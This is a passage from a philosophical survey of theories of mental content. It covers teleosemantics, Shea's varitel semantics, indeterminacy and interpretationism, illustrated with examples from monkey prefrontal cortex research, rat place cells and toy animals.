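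Sebastián and Artiga argue that a theory has to distinguish states that are about other mental states, such as the belief that one is seeing something red, from states that other mental states merely cause. This is their answer to the possible reply that yellow really is about red. They also describe circumstances in which Usher's conditions lead to the opposite mistake. If some other stimulus can trigger the belief directly, and that stimulus usually accompanies red things, the belief may correlate better with red things than with seeing red. It would then be about the red things by Usher's conditions. Whether someone could have beliefs about their own experience would depend on what happened to be near red things in their surroundings.

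Eliasmith anticipated part of the problem. He excludes from a state's referents anything related to it by the brain's computations, which would stop yellow from representing red. Sebastián and Artiga object that we need to know which states are representations, and of what, before we can say what the brain computes, and that the exclusion would prevent any brain state from representing another that is computationally related to it. The second objection seems stronger, since a purely causal description of the brain's circuits might answer the first. Sebastián and Artiga suggest adding functions, so that some states have the function of indicating things in the world and others have the function of indicating mental states. This would make content depend on history, which the statistical accounts had avoided.

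### What learning would correct

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, thinks that Dretske looked for content in the wrong period of an animal's life. In Dretske's (1988) theory, a state gets its content when learning puts it in control of some behaviour because of what it indicates. Buckner argues that if the state had to correlate perfectly with its content during learning, animals could not make mistakes while they learn, and they obviously do. If a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's state may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the bird's rewards do not single out any of these.

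Buckner proposes that a state represents the property it would systematically tend to indicate better if the animal revised it by learning from errors in its environment. A young animal may respond to a plastic decoy with the same state as to ducks. It has already learned to expect quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it gives more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. If such corrections tend to make the state a better indicator of ducks, the state was already about ducks when the decoy caused it.

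He illustrates the process with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a neural network that learns to predict its next input from its current one. When a prediction fails, the network adjusts its connections. It has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it cannot memorise every pattern and has to group those that predict the same things. Over time, the groups tend to match clusters of features that reliably occur together, and for simple animals these clusters are mostly natural kinds.

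The network detects an error by comparing the features it predicted with the features it received. Neither the network nor an outside teacher has to identify the state as being about ducks. The theory therefore need not be circular, even though content depends on errors and an error is a failure to match content. A correction can be wrong, but it will then usually lead to more failed predictions and further corrections.

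A state with no fixed output is no special problem for this theory, because a prediction can fail whether the animal approaches the duck, runs away or just watches. Hare and colleagues (2000) found that a subordinate chimpanzee prefers to take food that a dominant one cannot see. Some researchers conclude that chimpanzees represent what another animal sees, while others think they represent only a line from its eyes to an object. Buckner uses his theory to propose a test, which is whether chimpanzees can learn an open-ended variety of new signs of seeing that are unrelated to gaze. On this theory, frogs that never learn to stop snapping at pellets have no contents of this kind, although Buckner allows that they may have simpler ones.

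A drawback is that a state's content depends on a future that may not be settled. Suppose a child has one state for all small furry pets, and experience is about equally likely to turn it into a state for cats or one for dogs. Neither outcome is systematically likely, so on this theory the state doesn't yet represent cats or dogs, and it is unclear whether it represents pets. Buckner also refuses to say that a state represents something the animal could never learn to detect more reliably. This is reasonable when the question is whether chimpanzees represent seeing, but people have beliefs about the distant past that no experience of theirs would correct.

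### Absent causes and unused correlations

Millikan objected to causal theories that people can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it. This does not refute Neander's theory, which covers only sensory and perceptual states. But most human thoughts are not perceptual, and someone would have to explain how they get their contents from perceptual states. Thoughts about numbers and justice raise much the same problem. Appealing to correlation doesn't help with tomorrow either, because one day follows another whether or not anyone thinks about it, so the thought makes tomorrow no more probable. Buckner offers his theory only as an account of a basic kind of learned content, and suggests that social life and language may add another kind.

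Even in perception, a state may lack a causal connection to what it represents. Ganson objects that people see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection to it. Neander's theory has difficulty explaining how a state based on such cues could represent distance.

Correlations that no later mechanism uses create the opposite problem of too much content. Suppose the cells carrying M also fire slightly faster in warm weather, but nothing else in the animal responds to the difference. A researcher could estimate the temperature from these cells, just as a probe can sometimes detect a property in a neural network that the network doesn't use. If nothing else in the animal correlates better with warmth, the faster firing could meet both of Usher's conditions for representing it. On Neander's theory it represents nothing, because a response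 that never affected anything else could not have helped the animal's ancestors. Applying her theory therefore requires knowing which differences in a state's activity later mechanisms respond to, even if it doesn't matter what they do in response.

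## Content as the part a state plays in the process that explains success

Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), varitel semantics, combines the producer-based and consumer-based approaches. On this theory, a state's content depends on what the state contributes to the process by which a whole system succeeds at something. The state doesn't need a behaviour of its own, and no single mechanism has to be its consumer. Shea developed the theory for states such as those involved in guiding a reaching hand or processing an image. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases, so the theory doesn't directly explain why the belief about the umbrella in the closet is about an umbrella.

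### Task functions

For Shea, a system succeeds when it performs a task function, which is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, someone reaching for a target still touches it if an experimenter moves it during a rapid eye movement, even if the person doesn't notice the change. A ball that constantly shook itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome wouldn't be robust, because the ball doesn't respond to any input.

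An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Shea allows three ways for this to happen: natural selection, learning from feedback, and keeping an individual organism alive. He lists them separately because a more general definition would include too much. A leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not its task. (Designers can also give a machine a task function, but then its contents depend on what the designers had in mind.)

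Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, calls Shea's theory a hybrid because it combines teleosemantics with features that don't depend on history. The history it requires can be short. Suppose lightning in a swamp assembles two monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Shea holds that at first neither monkey is getting anything right or wrong. But once the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, the grapes have helped to keep it alive and reinforced its way of reaching. Getting grapes is then one of its task functions, and its internal states begin to have contents.

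### Unmediated explanatory information

The states inside a system must also have some relation to the world that the system can use, such as correlation. A thing *a* being in state F carries exploitable correlational information about *b* being G if, throughout some region, P(Gb | Fa) is always higher than P(Gb) or always lower, and there is a single reason for this. The requirement of a single reason excludes lucky guesses. Suppose someone learns that meat of a certain shade of green makes them ill, and so avoids leaves of the same shade. If the leaves happen to contain a toxin, the person is right to avoid them, but only by accident, because bacteria explain the correlation in meat and something else explains it in leaves.

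Every state carries a great deal of correlational information. Shea selects the part that determines content by defining unmediated explanatory information, or UE information. A correlation between a component of a system and a condition in the world is UE information if it meets three requirements:

1. The correlation is exploitable in the sense just given.
2. It helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, that is, how the outcomes became stabilised, how the system produces them robustly, or both. It must do so through the system's components implementing an algorithm.
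3. Its role in this explanation is unmediated, which means that the explanation doesn't depend on a further correlation between the condition and something else.

If a component R carries unmediated explanatory (UE) information about a condition C, then R represents C. This is sufficient for having content, though Shea allows that there may be other sufficient conditions. "Unmediated" describes the explanation, not the state, so a state can carry UE information even if its effect on behaviour depends on many other states.

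The third requirement excludes "little black thing" as the content of the frog's signal. The signal correlates with small black things, but this explains how frogs fed themselves only if we add that small black things near frogs are usually nutritious insects. The signal's correlation with nutritious insects explains it without that addition. In a reply to reviewers of the book, Shea notes that real animals usually use such an early visual signal for several purposes, which would favour "little black thing" after all.

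### A machine that finds its charger

Shea's simplest example is a machine that moves back and forth along a line and has to recharge at a power source. One of its four internal states, t, varies at random until the machine happens to reach the power source, and recharging then fixes t's value. From then on, the machine returns to the power source from anywhere on the line. The table gives invented figures for two such machines, which are both 40 cm along the line but have power sources in different places.

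| Internal state | What it correlates with | Power source at 70 cm | Power source at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | The machine's position | 40 | 40 |
| t | The position of the power source | 70 | 20 |
| δ = t − r | The distance and direction to the power source | 30 | −20 |
| a, calculated from δ | The machine's velocity | Forwards | Backwards |

The value of r is the same in both machines, but one goes forwards and the other goes backwards. No single movement follows from r, so the second premise of the argument from mediation is true of r. But r still has content, because its correlation with position helps to explain how the machine reaches its power source.

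The algorithm as a whole determines which correlation matters for each state. Once t has a fixed value, r correlates with the distance to the power source as well as it does with the machine's position. But if r represented that distance, subtracting it from t would be pointless, because the machine would already have the answer. The subtraction makes sense if r represents where the machine is, t represents where the power source is, and δ represents how far apart they are.

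Now suppose a lamp at one end lights the line, so r also correlates with brightness. r doesn't represent brightness, because brightness explains the machine's success only when combined with the fact that it varies with position. The account also allows for error. If a fault makes r 10 too high, the first machine stops at 60 cm, where r is 70 and δ is 0, and it fails to recharge because r misrepresents its position.

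Shea also suggests a practical test for UE information, which is to look for the correlation that would most improve the system's chances of success if strengthened and most reduce them if weakened. If brightness is only a rough guide to position, making r follow position more closely would help the machine more than making it follow brightness more closely.

The test doesn't always settle what a state represents. ALCOVE, a neural network that sorts objects into categories, has input nodes that respond to features such as size, hidden nodes that each respond to one particular object, and output nodes that give the category. A hidden node's activity correlates with both the object and its category. Confusing two objects of the same category does no harm, so improving either correlation would help the network equally. Shea concludes that the hidden node represents the object, because the sequence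 "features, object, category" includes a step the network takes that "features, category, category" leaves out.

This way of assigning content requires knowing which algorithm a system implements. Shea points to model-based fMRI, in which researchers work out which algorithms could produce a person's choices, then look for brain areas whose activity changes from trial to trial in step with the quantities each algorithm calculates. Causal abstraction tests hypotheses about which algorithm an artificial network implements by changing the network's internal states and comparing the effects.

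### Monkeys that judge colour or motion

In the charger example, every state affects every movement. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied a case in which some information has almost no effect on behaviour in many trials. They showed two macaques a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The researchers varied the strength of the motion and the colour independently, so the same dots could require opposite answers under different cues. Both monkeys learned to follow the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

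Mante and colleagues tested the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. They recorded 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons, in and around a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined them afterwards.

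Single neurons typically responded to a mixture of colour, motion, context and the coming choice, so the researchers treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one dimension for each recording. They then looked for directions in this space along which activity varied with each of the four variables. While a monkey watched the dots, the point moved gradually along the choice direction. It also moved along the motion and colour directions, by an amount that depended on the strength of each.

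These movements were about as large when a feature was irrelevant as when it was relevant. Strong motion moved the point further on colour trials than medium motion did on motion trials, even though only the medium motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. The irrelevant information had reached the prefrontal cortex but made little difference there. This held for motion in both monkeys and for colour in one. In the other monkey, the response to colour looked much like the response to a choice, and the researchers could not rule out early filtering. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) also reports both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex, based on a new method of analysis.

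### How a network can ignore what it contains

To find out how the same input could affect the choice in one context and not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on a similar task. The network was recurrent, meaning that its units send signals back to one another. It received separate signals for motion, colour and context. They trained it only to give the right answer, +1 or −1, at the end of each trial, and did not specify how it should select the relevant signal. After training, its activity resembled the monkeys' neural activity in the main respects, including the strong response to irrelevant signals.

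In each context, the network has a row of states in which its activity stays almost still when there is no input. The position along this row records the evidence so far, and the two ends correspond to the two choices. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushes the activity off the row, then the activity returns. Where on the row it returns depends on what the researchers call the selection vector, which changes with the context.

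In an example with invented numbers, a pulse has three components, which give its push along the choice, motion and colour directions. A motion pulse is (1, 2, 0) and a colour pulse is (1, 0, 2). Close to the row, a pulse's lasting effect on the choice is the sum of its components, each multiplied by the matching component of the selection vector.

| | Motion pulse (1, 2, 0) | Colour pulse (1, 0, 2) |
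|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift towards a choice | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting shift in the motion context, with selection vector (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Lasting shift in the colour context, with selection vector (1, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 |

At first, both pulses push the network equally far towards a choice. In the motion context, the network then doubles the effect of the motion pulse and cancels the effect of the colour pulse. In the colour context, it does the opposite. The network can therefore receive both signals at full strength and still base its choice on only one of them.

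It is less certain that the monkeys' brains work this way. In the monkeys, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, but in the network they lasted as long as the input. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found two kinds of model that fitted the monkeys' prefrontal responses equally well. In one, context changes how the prefrontal cortex processes its inputs, as in the trained network, and in the other, it slightly changes the inputs themselves. The finding that irrelevant information is present doesn't depend on which model is right.

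### Whether the ignored state still represents colour

Shea argues that the monkey's colour state represents colour even on motion trials, when it has almost no effect on what the monkey does. The monkey's task function is to get juice, which it does in both contexts. The explanation of how it does so includes a state that follows the colour, a state that follows the motion, and a state that indicates which of them will earn a reward. The colour state has its content because of its part in this arrangement. Shea therefore rejects the view that the state represents colour only on colour trials and merely correlates with it on the others, since that view leaves out how the same state works when the cue changes.

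One could also merge the context, colour and motion into one large state, which would restore a fixed link with the eye movement. Shea objects that this would hide how the system works, since the brain tracks the context separately and uses it to select one kind of information.

On Shea's theory, a brain response can therefore carry information about colour without representing colour. If a monkey had learned only the motion task, its prefrontal cortex might still have responded to colour, but this response would represent colour only if it helped to explain the monkey's success at some other task.

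The state also may not represent the colour of the dots. Shea suggests contents such as "the preponderant colour is red". But Mante and colleagues defined their colour direction by which target the colour favoured, not by whether the dots were red or green, so the signal they measured could represent something like "the colour favours this target". To decide between the two, we would need to know whether the monkey's brain matches the colour of the dots to the colour of the targets before or after the measured signal arises.

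### The rat's map

Rats have neurons in the hippocampus called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. One cell may fire only in the top right corner of a box, and another only halfway down the left side. Neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places, so the cells aren't laid out like a map. But as a rat explores, the cells for nearby places come to activate one another.

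When the rat is still, place cells fire in sequences that no longer depend on where it is. Some sequences repeat routes it has taken, and others match a route it is about to take, often to a place where it has found food or seen someone put food. Shea takes this as evidence that rats use the sequences to plan. In a simplified version of the process, several sequences occur for routes to the food, and the rat takes the route whose sequence is shortest.

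Suppose a rat at A wants food at E. It can go through B, or through C and then D. Before it moves, the cells for A, B and E fire in turn, and so do the cells for A, C, D and E. The sequence through B is shorter, so the rat goes that way. The cell for C fired, but the rat didn't go there. If the path through B is blocked another day, the cell for C may fire as part of a plan that the rat carries out. If the food is at C, the same cell may fire at the end of a sequence instead of in the middle.

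No behaviour follows from cell C's firing, and the firing has no obvious consumer. As Shea points out, a single place cell's activity has to interact with that of many others before it affects what the rat does. Papineau's procedure would therefore be hard to start here. Shea instead looks at what each part of the map contributes to getting the rat to the food.

### Structural correspondence

Shea's explanation of the map relies on a second kind of exploitable relation, called structural correspondence. A structural correspondence is a function f from vehicles to things in the world that preserves a relation. This means that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂, V(v₁, v₂) holds if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds. For the rat, V holds between two place cells that activate each other, and H holds between two places that are close together.

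Such correspondences are far too common to determine content on their own. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. Shea contrasts the pebbles with the Survey of India's maps, which were useful because people could easily see distances on paper, and these matched distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government.

He therefore calls a structural correspondence exploitable only if two conditions hold:

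- Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to the relation V between the vehicles.
- The relation H, and the things it holds between, matter for the system's task functions.

Suppose there is an exploitable correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on the things they correspond to. If this correspondence also plays an unmediated role in explaining, through an algorithm, how the system performs its task functions, then V holding between two vehicles represents that H holds between the corresponding things. For example, when two place cells activate each other, this represents that their places are close together. The representation can be useful without being exactly true, because a rat can choose a good route with roughly correct distances.

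Correlation still matters in this account. Each place cell represents a particular place because it fires there as the rat moves around, and the rat uses that firing to work out where it is. Shea adds that a new cell could join the map without ever having responded to a place, and could represent one because of its connections to other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a paper map stands for a place because of its distance from other dots.

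The honeybee's dance shows why a relation between vehicles has to be used in order to represent anything. The difference between two dances corresponds to the difference between two directions of flight, but a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with another. The relation between dances therefore represents nothing, even though each dance represents a location. If rats never used the connections between place cells to choose a route, Shea would have to say much the same about those connections. His account of the map's content therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that rats use it to plan routes.

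### Unexploited content

Robert Cummins and his colleagues object to this emphasis on use. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), they argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it cannot currently exploit. They think that any theory of content suitable for cognitive science must allow for this, and that teleosemantics cannot.

A toy car that Cummins described in an earlier book illustrates unexploited content. A card inside the car has a slot whose bends match those of a track. As the car moves forward, a pin moves along the slot and steers the wheels, so the car gets round the track without sensing the walls. The shape of the slot also shows whether the second bend is sharper than the fifth, but the car has no mechanism for comparing bends. If the card already represents which bend is sharper, that content is unexploited.

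Shea's theory implies that it doesn't yet represent this, because nothing in the car is sensitive to the relation between the two bends. However, he calls a correspondence like this one potentially exploitable if the system could easily become sensitive to it. If someone added a mechanism that compared bends and used the result to choose a speed, the correspondence could then explain the car's success and so become content.

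This seems enough to explain how a system can learn to use something that was already there. The match between the card and the track existed before the car could use it, whether or not we call it content. Cummins could reply that the card, unlike the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, is already a representation of the track, so there is less danger of finding content everywhere. But we would still need a way to decide which of the card's many unused relations have content. For example, the card's thickness might vary with the height of the trees beside the track, but it would be odd to say that the card therefore represents the trees.

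Shea's theory also allows a system to leave content unused for some purposes. If a rat uses the distances in its map to plan routes, the map represents those distances even if the rat cannot yet use them to judge which of two foods is closer to its nest. The theory excludes only content that has never helped to explain success at any task.

### Egan's objection

Frances Egan thinks content is a gloss that researchers put on computations to suit their purposes, and she argues that this is also true of content on Shea's theory. As Shea describes her objection, she is willing to grant that causal relations are objective. But a state has many such relations to the world, and she thinks preferring unmediated explanations to mediated ones reflects our interests.

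Shea answers with an example about the rat. Suppose that a place cell fires when the rat is at location L, and that setting off from L in a certain direction has led it to food. The cell's firing correlates with three conditions:

- The rat is at L.
- The rat is somewhere with a little black dot on the floor.
- The rat is somewhere from which certain landmarks appear at certain angles to one another.

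Of these conditions, only the rat's being at L caused it to reach the food when it set off in that direction. The dot and the view of the landmarks are relevant only because they make it likely that the rat is at L. Shea concludes that what matters is which condition caused the success that reinforced the behaviour, and that this doesn't depend on anyone's interests. He compares this to the length of a text. Longer texts are usually harder to explain, but a text's length depends on its number of words, not on how hard it is to explain.

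The reply is convincing for states whose content directly affects whether an action succeeds, but it is harder to apply to states earlier in the processing. Suppose an animal's visual system combines a state for surface colour with a state for movement in small areas to produce a state for the direction in which a whole object is moving. The animal gets a reward for reaching to where the object is going, and the object's surface colour is not a cause of that reward.

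Shea solves this by starting with the later state and asking why it correlates with the object's direction. The explanation must include both the steps inside the animal and the matching conditions outside it. The colour state and the local motion state together cause the later state, and the colours and local motions in the world together make it likely that the object is moving in that direction. Each earlier state represents the outside condition that matches its part in the process.

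This account depends on a correct division of the process into steps. If one researcher treats the path from the eye to the colour state as a single step and another treats it as five, the second will find more states with contents. Shea can say that both describe the same causal facts at different levels of detail, as long as they do not give the same state different contents. If two equally good descriptions did, Egan's objection would still apply.

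Egan also objects that content adds nothing to Shea's explanations, because correlations between internal states and the world already explain how the organism succeeds. Shea replies that correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but not why that outcome is a success. A monkey that always reaches to the right of a grape is as reliable as one that reaches for the grape. To explain why only the second succeeds, we also need to know which outcomes have fed each monkey or reinforced its behaviour. On Shea's theory, content depends on these facts as well as on the correlations.

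## Whether mediation makes content more or less determinate

When a state affects behaviour through many other states, we have more behaviour to interpret it by. That could make its content easier to determine than the content of the frog's signal, which philosophers still dispute. But our interpretation then also depends on what the other states represent, and if we reinterpret several states at once, the new interpretation may fit the behaviour just as well.

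### How more uses narrow content

In *Teleosemántica e indeterminación*, the Spanish version of an article he published in English the same year, Papineau (1998) argued that mediation makes content more determinate. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, quotes him as saying that animals without beliefs and desires are "cognitively too simple to have mental states with definite contents". The frog's signal only leads to a snap, so nothing determines whether it means "fly" or "food". A belief combines with many desires, which gives it a definite content in the way success semantics describes.

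Papineau came to attribute more definite content to the states of simple creatures. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he held that these states have contents only relative to a biological system, so the same state has different contents when viewed as part of different systems. By 2016 he had accepted that such states have specific functions, and he now holds that the frog's signal represents a flying insect. On this view, a state can have a definite content without being mediated.

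Bergman doubts that specific functions make content determinate. The frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects, so its prey-catching system could equally well have the specific function of catching non-poisonous flying insects. If he is right, Papineau's earlier idea that more uses would help to fix content is still useful.

Bergman's version of that idea covers how a state arises as well as what it does. He imagines a frog that learns to associate the pop of a pellet gun with the unpleasant feeling of swallowing a pellet. After a pop, small dark moving things no longer produce its prey signal. If the signal represented small dark moving things, the frog would have learned to miss some of them, even though it had become better at feeding itself. Bergman concludes that the signal was about flies, or edible things, all along. Schulte pointed out to him that the signal's content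 might instead have changed as the frog learned.

In his account of what a belief does, Bergman, like Papineau, looks for a condition that all the belief's uses share. Papineau required that a true belief ensure the satisfaction of any desire. Bergman finds this too strict and requires only that the belief's uses normally depend on the shared condition to succeed.

As we add uses of a state, the set of conditions they all share can shrink but not grow. This is how adding bathing removed fresh water from the content of the tiger's state. But when we compare uses in this way, we hold the contents of the other states fixed, and those contents are also in question.

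### Two contents that can change together

An animal lives in a narrow stream that runs from north to south. There is food on one bank, and the animal has to turn left or right to reach it. The right turn to make depends on which bank has the food and which way the animal is facing:

- S is the bank with the food (0 for east, 1 for west).
- C is the direction the animal is facing (0 for north, 1 for south).
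- M and K are two internal states. Normally M = S and K = C.
- The animal turns right if M and K are the same and left if they differ. In other words, its turn is M XOR K, with 0 for right and 1 for left.

This is the pond example again, except that the context is now a fact about the world that the animal must also track. On the ordinary reading, M = 0 represents that the food is on the east bank, and K = 0 that the animal is facing north. On the reversed reading, M = 0 represents that the food is on the west bank, and K = 0 that the animal is facing south.

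| M | K | Turn | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Food east, facing north | Food west, facing south |
| 0 | 1 | Left | Food east, facing south | Food west, facing north |
| 1 | 0 | Left | Food west, facing north | Food east, facing south |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Food west, facing south | Food east, facing north |

In every row, the turn would get the animal to the food in both situations described, because XOR depends only on whether its inputs differ, and reversing both inputs doesn't change that: (not-S) XOR (not-C) = S XOR C. On either reading, if M and K are both true, the animal reaches the food.

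The two readings also predict the same failures. On the ordinary reading, the animal misses the food when exactly one of its states is false. If both are false, the errors cancel out and it turns the correct way. The reversed reading swaps true and false for every state, so a case with exactly one false state still has exactly one. No observation of where the animal turns, or whether it finds food, could favour one reading over the other.

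There are many more readings like these. The food's bank and the animal's direction give four possible situations, and we could let M = 0 be true in any set of them, with M = 1 true in the rest. That makes 16 possible contents for M, and each can be paired with a content for K that predicts the same successes. On one of these readings, M represents which way the animal is facing and K represents where the food is.

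Mediation allows more freedom in assigning content to M than a fixed link to behaviour would. If M alone made the animal turn right, M would represent food on the right, and reversing that content would mean that the animal failed whenever M was true.

### What breaks the tie

The readings differ most obviously in how M and K arise. M is normally 0 when the food is on the east bank. Suppose that, on the ordinary reading, M and K are each correct 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. In 100 attempts, both states are true 81 times and both are false once, so the animal finds food 82 times. On the reversed reading, both states are false in 81 of those 82 successes, so the animal finds nearly all its food through pairs of errors that happen to cancel out.

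A teleosemantic theory can rule this out by requiring a state to correspond to the world in the way that explains past successes. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, includes this requirement in what he regards as the common core of teleosemantic theories. When the animal's ancestors fed successfully, M = 0 went with food on the east bank, so that is what M = 0 represents. A theory that considers only which contents would make actions succeed needs to add a requirement like this. Papineau could add one without returning to a causal theory, since M could often be wrong as long as most successes came from cases in which it was right.

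A second task can also settle what the states represent. Suppose the food on the east bank is always shellfish, the food on the west bank is always fruit, and the animal's stomach prepares for shellfish when M is 0 and for fruit when M is 1. Preparing for shellfish is useful only if the food is on the east bank, so M = 0 can't represent food on the west bank. This also settles what K represents, even though K has no effect on the stomach. If M = 0 represents food on the east bank, turning right when both states are 0 succeeds only if the animal is facing north, so K = 0 must represent facing north.

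The number of uses matters less than how they combine the states. If the animal sometimes turned away from the food to avoid a rival, that would be another use of M. But the turn would again depend only on whether M and K differed, so all 16 readings would remain possible. More uses therefore narrow a state's content only if some of them use it apart from the states it is usually combined with.

In the stomach example, shellfish and the east bank always go together in this stream, so M = 0 could still represent either that there is food on the east bank or that there is shellfish to eat. Finding the states' causes doesn't settle this, because both conditions hold whenever M is correct.

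### Choosing among properties that go together

In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez shows why an animal's success cannot determine which of these contents its internal state has. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that switches on near orange, round things and makes him eat them. Most of these are peaches, which are good for him.

In an example with invented numbers, Democritus comes across 20 orange, round things, of which 16 are peaches. A peach benefits him by 5 and anything else harms him by 1. If the mechanism detects peaches, it has 16 hits worth 5 each and four false alarms that each subtract 1, for a total of 76. If it detects orange, round things, it has 20 hits with an average value of 3.8, which is also 76. The second description counts the false alarms as hits but lowers the average value of a hit, and the two changes cancel out, as with M and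 K.

Martínez proposes that whatever holds these properties together should determine the content. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because peach trees produce more peach trees, whose fruit has the same properties. Some philosophers of science identify natural kinds with clusters of properties that a mechanism keeps together in this way. Martínez starts with the properties that explain why the detector evolved, finds the mechanism that keeps them together, and adds the other properties that this mechanism maintains. The resulting cluster is the kind "peach", which is what Democritus's state represents.

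Several mechanisms might keep the same properties together. For example, if the whole Earth were one self-regulating system, it would maintain the properties of peaches along with those of the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism that maintains the smallest set of properties.

Artiga objects that patterns of light on the retina also help to explain why such detectors evolved, and nothing in the proposal excludes them from the cluster. He also doubts that redness is a cluster of properties, although animals can represent it. In his own solution, he first excludes the light the same way other consumer-based theories do. He then chooses, from the properties that explain the consumer's past success, the one that best explains why the others occur together.

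Honeybees, for instance, collect water and cool their nests by letting it evaporate. The substance they collect must be liquid and have a cooling effect. Being water explains both properties, but neither property explains why it is water, so Artiga concludes that the bees' state represents water. But dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers. Being a mosquito explains why some of their prey is small and nutritious, but not why the aphids are. Artiga accepts that the dragonfly's state represents something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and regards "bug" as a good approximation.

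Artiga's method would give an unclear result for the stream. Whether M represents the bank or the shellfish depends on whether something about the east bank explains why shellfish live there. Both philosophers offer their rules only as sufficient conditions for content in simple cases, and Martínez expects the contents of human beliefs to have more complicated origins.

### Accepting more than one content

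Bergman thinks we should stop trying to remove all of the indeterminacy. In his 2021 paper, he argues that philosophers can't agree on the content of the frog's signal even before they apply their theories, so they have nothing to test the theories against. He explains this disagreement by saying that the signal has both of the contents they favour, "insect" and "small dark thing".

This would be a serious problem if it prevented content from doing what we expect of it. In the 2024 paper, Bergman lists three expectations: a content should provide a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour, and be something the state carries information about. He argues that several contents can meet these expectations together. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is correct in representing a speck and incorrect in representing an insect. "Insect" makes better sense of the snap, but the signal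 is a more reliable sign of a speck.

Bergman accepts indeterminacy only for contents that complement each other. A signal that represented both the presence and the absence of an insect could not carry information about both or make an action reasonable in light of both. He can therefore accept some indeterminacy without accepting the reversed reading of M alongside the ordinary one.

He first defended the view by comparing it to vagueness. The word "bald" has no precise boundary, but people still communicate well with it. In 2024 he withdrew the comparison because the frog's signal clearly meets the conditions for having each of several contents, whereas it is unclear which precise content meets the conditions for a vague word.

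Artiga objects that a dragonfly's state could not plausibly represent something black, non-poisonous, nutritious and so on all at once, and that accepting this would leave many human brain states without definite contents. Bergman's broad version of teleosemantics also allows the frog's signal to represent an image on its retina, which hardly anyone believes it does. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this result or adopt a stricter theory.

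Bergman agrees with most philosophers that beliefs have definite contents, apart from vagueness, and he explains this by their many causes and uses. Martínez has suggested a difficulty even for beliefs. Someone may believe that there was food inside the volcano Pinatubo during an eruption, but no belief about food in such a place could have helped anyone to eat. Past successes with ordinary beliefs about food would then fit several rules for assigning contents to beliefs, and these rules disagree about the Pinatubo belief. Bergman thinks teleosemantics gives grounds for choosing between the rules, but he has not yet argued for this in detail. One way to choose is to appeal to concepts that recur in more useful beliefs.

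### The best overall interpretation

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each defended a version of interpretationism, the view that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of it would attribute to it. Mediation is no special problem for this view, because interpretationists don't try to match each belief with a behaviour of its own.

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett differ over what makes an interpretation best. Davidson's principle of charity tells us to interpret others as mostly right about their surroundings. In the stream example, it favours the ordinary reading, on which M is true nine times out of ten, over the reversed reading, on which it is true only once in ten. Lewis also preferred contents that involve natural properties. This counts against some of the more contrived readings of M, but it does not decide between these two, because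 food on the west bank is as natural a condition as food on the east bank. Dennett recommends attributing the beliefs that a creature ought to have, given its situation and needs, and then checking how well they predict what it does. Both readings give the same predictions, but an animal that can see food on the east bank ought to believe that the food is there.

Davidson compared equally good interpretations of a creature's states to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. He would not conclude that the states were vague or unreal if several interpretations were equally good. He thought any one of them would be a complete description, whereas Bergman thinks a complete description has to list all of a state's contents.

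Interpretationism is less helpful for finding the content of a particular internal state. We can interpret the animal as believing that there is food on the east bank without deciding that M carries this belief. Another animal might make all the same turns without having separate states for the food and its own direction. Based on their behaviour, we would attribute the same beliefs to both animals, although only one has a state like M.

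### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan separates mathematical content from cognitive content. Mathematical content belongs to the function that a mechanism computes. For example, an early stage of vision in David Marr's theory takes the brightness at each point of an image and computes a smoothed measure of how sharply it changes. The mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system. Egan treats cognitive content, such as "edge", as a gloss that helps researchers explain how computing this function enables the animal to see.

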